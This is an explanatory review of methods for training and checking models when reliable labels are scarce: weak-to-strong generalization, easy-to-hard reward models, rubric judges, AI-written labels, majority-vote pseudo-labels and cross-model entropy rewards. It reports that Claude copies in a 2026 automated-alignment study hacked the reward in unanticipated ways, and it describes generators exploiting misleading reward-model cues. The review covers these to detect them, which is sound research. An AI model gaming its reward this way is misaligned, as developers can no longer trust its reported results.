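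Burns and colleagues list reasons why these results may be too optimistic. Pretraining text contains plenty of human-level work on these tasks, so the abilities they tested might be easier to elicit than superhuman ones. Future models may also be very good at predicting human mistakes, and therefore at copying them. The team did not train a generator against any of the resulting reward models, which might become less accurate under that optimisation.

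Later work has found other limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the student's error that depend on how accurate the weak teacher is and how well its predicted probabilities match its actual accuracy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on pictures degraded in 19 ways, such as by noise or blur. The student did worse than its teacher under 11 of the 19 types of degradation.

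PGR can also mislead. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a PGR of 1,537.5% for one student. A gain of 1.23 percentage points over the teacher would produce that figure if the ceiling were only 0.08 points above the teacher, so a very high PGR may only reflect a small gap between teacher and ceiling. If the teacher beats the ceiling, the denominator is negative, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid.

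Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 study with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two human researchers spent seven days on methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat data. Copies of Claude reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. The copies had access to an evaluation server, and computing PGR requires ground truth, so true labels guided the search even though the student never trained on them. Anthropic's technical post on the study reports that the copies also hacked the reward in ways the company had not anticipated. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results vanished in production.

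Comparing the student with its teacher won't reveal mistakes the student has copied. To catch them, experts would have to answer a sample of the same questions independently, taking as long as they need, and developers would have to avoid using those answers when searching for better methods.

### From easy problems to hard ones

When labels on hard problems are unreliable, developers can train a reward model on reliable labels for easy problems and hope that it also works on the hard ones. Since judging a solution can be easier than producing one, the reward model might generalize to hard problems better than the generator does.

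Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on competition mathematics. They gave the models solutions and answers for problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3, which they treated as easy, and only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Their reward models scored each step of a solution, and some also judged the final answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems that seven-billion-parameter generators solved.

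| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Then PPO on easy problems, rewarding correct answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| Then PPO on all problems, adding the easy-trained reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| SFT on problems of every level | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |

At every difficulty level, the reward-trained generator beat the one trained on solutions, but nearly all of its improvement was on easy problems. The percentages imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the rise in accuracy on them from 14.9% to 16.0% amounts to three more solved. With iterative DPO in place of PPO, adding the hard questions to training lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

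The case is stronger when the reward model only chooses among finished solutions. Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a vote over their answers, weighted by the reward model's scores. This beat a plain majority vote, by a wider margin on the harder problems. They also trained a 34-billion-parameter code model and a reward model only on introductory programming tasks. On interview-level tasks, using the reward model to choose the best of 16 programs raised the share that passed every test from 3.3% to 10.7%.

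For the labels in the table, ChatGPT wrote the solutions and an automatic procedure, rather than a person, marked the steps. Sun and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels, so answers to hard problems influenced which generator they kept.

A reward model trained on easy problems may have learned cues, such as a tidy layout, that correlate with correctness only on easy problems. The generator can then exploit those cues on hard problems, raising its reward without getting more answers right. Developers can detect this with a few hundred hard problems with known answers, provided they don't also use those problems to choose a checkpoint. If no hard problem has a known answer, they could commission experts to solve a few.

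### Rubrics and AI-written feedback

When no program can check an answer, a language model can still judge it against a checklist of criteria, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) computes rewards this way. If the judge is unsure about a criterion, developers can ask it several times and award partial credit, such as 0.75 for three yeses out of four. *Soft-SVeRL* combines this repeated voting with continued training of the judge, partly on gold labels. It also adds a term to keep training from collapsing when the generator judges itself.

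Collecting more votes cannot make up for a criterion missing from the checklist. If a medical checklist leaves out drug interactions, a dangerous answer can earn full marks from every judge. A doctor who reads some top-scoring answers without seeing the checklist could notice what is missing.

AI-written preferences replace human comparisons. Le and colleagues (2026) tested how well such labels can substitute for the originals, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. People made the comparisons in some of these datasets, including Anthropic's, but a language model made those in UltraFeedback. For each dataset, the researchers trained a small reward model, with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters, on half of the original labels and used it to relabel the other half. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on the new labels and compared it with one of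 the same size trained on the original labels.

On new examples from the same dataset, the reward models trained on AI-written labels often matched or came close to the one trained on the original labels. They were much less reliable on other datasets labeled for the same quality, such as harmlessness. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on Anthropic's harmlessness data but by only 0.52 on another harmlessness dataset. The student with the PGR of 1,537.5% did 0.39 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data.

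Le and colleagues suspect that training on a weak model's labels overwrites useful features that the large model learned in pretraining. They added a penalty for moving the large model's activations away from their original values. The penalty gave the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one student trained on the HelpSteer3 helpfulness dataset scored 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness dataset.

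The labeller in these experiments was a small model trained on the original labels. A large model prompted with a rubric might do better or worse. The transfer scores compare each student with its teacher, so they don't show how much accuracy training on the original labels would have preserved on the other datasets. None of the students was used to train a generator.

A reward model trained on an AI labeller's choices can learn preferences that people don't share, and testing it on labels from the same AI would not reveal them. To detect them, developers need comparisons made by people, on prompts from a different source than the training data.

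### Majority votes as labels

For problems with short answers, a developer can train a generator without a teacher. The generator answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, a label used as if it were true. Group-relative training then rewards the attempts that match the pseudo-label.

Suppose three attempts out of eight give the correct answer, 15, and the other five all give 12. The vote labels 12 as correct, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.77 and each correct one −1.29. With the true label, the signs would be reversed. Training therefore moves the generator toward the wrong answer, and more attempts are likely to give 12 on the next pass. Once all eight give 12, every advantage is zero, so further training on this question leaves the mistake in place.

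When the correct answer is already the most common one, the same process makes the generator more reliable, so scores tend to rise at first. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on majority votes, and scores rose early and then fell rapidly. The share of correct votes began falling before the scores did. When the team used the known answers to remove the wrong votes, training remained stable, which is good evidence that the wrong votes caused the collapse.

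*CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has one model, the coach, write maths problems for another, the player, which learns from majority votes among its own answers. The method discards any problem on which fewer than 20% or more than 80% of the player's answers agree. Training this way raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by 4.9 points. The paper calls the method data-free, but the coach's reward depends on the change in the player's accuracy on a fixed set of competition problems. The known answers to those problems therefore steer training, although the player never learns from them directly. The coach also trained on 4,000 outside examples beforehand.

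A high reward under majority voting means only that the attempts agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that models whose training reward levels off quickly tend to memorise answers, and that their written reasoning doesn't support those answers. It recommends watching for a reward that has stopped rising while results on other tests stay flat. SFT on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning restored learning where longer reinforcement learning was unlikely to help. Developers can also catch agreement on wrong answers by tracking how often the vote is right on a small set of problems with independently checked answers.

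### Buying a few true labels

Wang and colleagues asked which true labels would be worth buying if a developer could afford only some. Their measure compares the advantages that a group of answers would get from the true label with those it gets from the vote:

gap = √( Σ (A_i − Ã_i)² ),

where A_i is the advantage of answer i under the true label and Ã_i its advantage under the vote. In the example with 12 and 15, the gap is 5.66, the largest possible for eight answers. If none of the eight had been correct, the true advantages would all be zero and the gap would be 2.83. If the vote is right, the gap is zero and buying the label changes nothing.

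Nobody can compute the gap before buying the label, so the team's method, CARE, predicts it. One small classifier estimates whether each vote is correct, using the spread of the answers, their lengths and the generator's internal activations. In the maths runs, CARE kept the 10% to 25% of votes that looked most reliable and gave less weight to the more doubtful of these. For the remaining problems, a second classifier estimated the gap, and CARE bought true labels where the estimate was largest and dropped the rest.

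The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests. The true labels were the dataset's reference answers.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true labels chosen at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true labels chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
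| All true labels | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

True labels for a random fifth of the problems barely helped, because wrong votes on the rest still drove training. Training on those labels alone worked better than combining them with the votes. With the same budget, CARE closed 71%, 55% and 88% of the gap between majority votes and full labelling. On logic puzzles, the smallest model scored 3.6% with votes, 21.0% with CARE and 20.9% with all the true labels.

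However, CARE buys labels only for problems whose votes look unreliable, so if the first classifier wrongly rates the votes on some kind of problem as reliable, CARE never gets the labels that would correct the error. Buying labels for a small random sample of the problems with votes rated reliable would expose such errors. CARE also assumes that someone can supply a true answer for a price, so it is better suited to tasks whose answers are expensive to check than to tasks that nobody can judge.

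### Scoring text by another model's surprise

Majority voting doesn't work for an essay, because no two attempts match. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, instead reward a generator for writing text that a second model finds probable. For each token, the cross-model entropy is

−log π_v(token | prompt and preceding text),

where π_v is the second model's probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. Training uses the negative of this cost as the reward.

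The team trained generators with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, without its preference labels. The second model was a somewhat larger one from Google's Gemma family. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the outputs, and no humans did. The trained generators beat their starting versions in every comparison, with win rates between 52.5% and 71.4%. The paper also claims that its generator matches a version of the OLMo model trained with DPO, but the generator's win rate in that comparison was only 44.0%, counting ties as half a win.

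To measure how much of the gain came from the second model's knowledge, a control run gave that model random weights. A Qwen generator trained this way still won 55.8% of comparisons with its starting version. With trained second models, the generator won between about 59% and 70%, and more capable second models generally led to better results. It won 63% when its own starting version served as the second model.

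Gorbett and Shirazi argue that the generator can't game this reward by agreeing with itself, since the second model is separate. It can still move toward whatever the second model finds likely. The average reward equals

−KL(π ‖ π_v) − H(π),

where H(π), the entropy, measures how varied the generator's outputs are. Training therefore pulls the generator toward the second model and also favours less variety. They report no such loss of variety, but they did not test long training runs.

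Two models trained on similar web text can also learn the same popular misconception. A false statement that fits that misconception then earns a higher reward than a surprising truth. To catch such errors, a person would have to check the claims in high-reward answers against original sources, or run the experiments or calculations that the answers describe.
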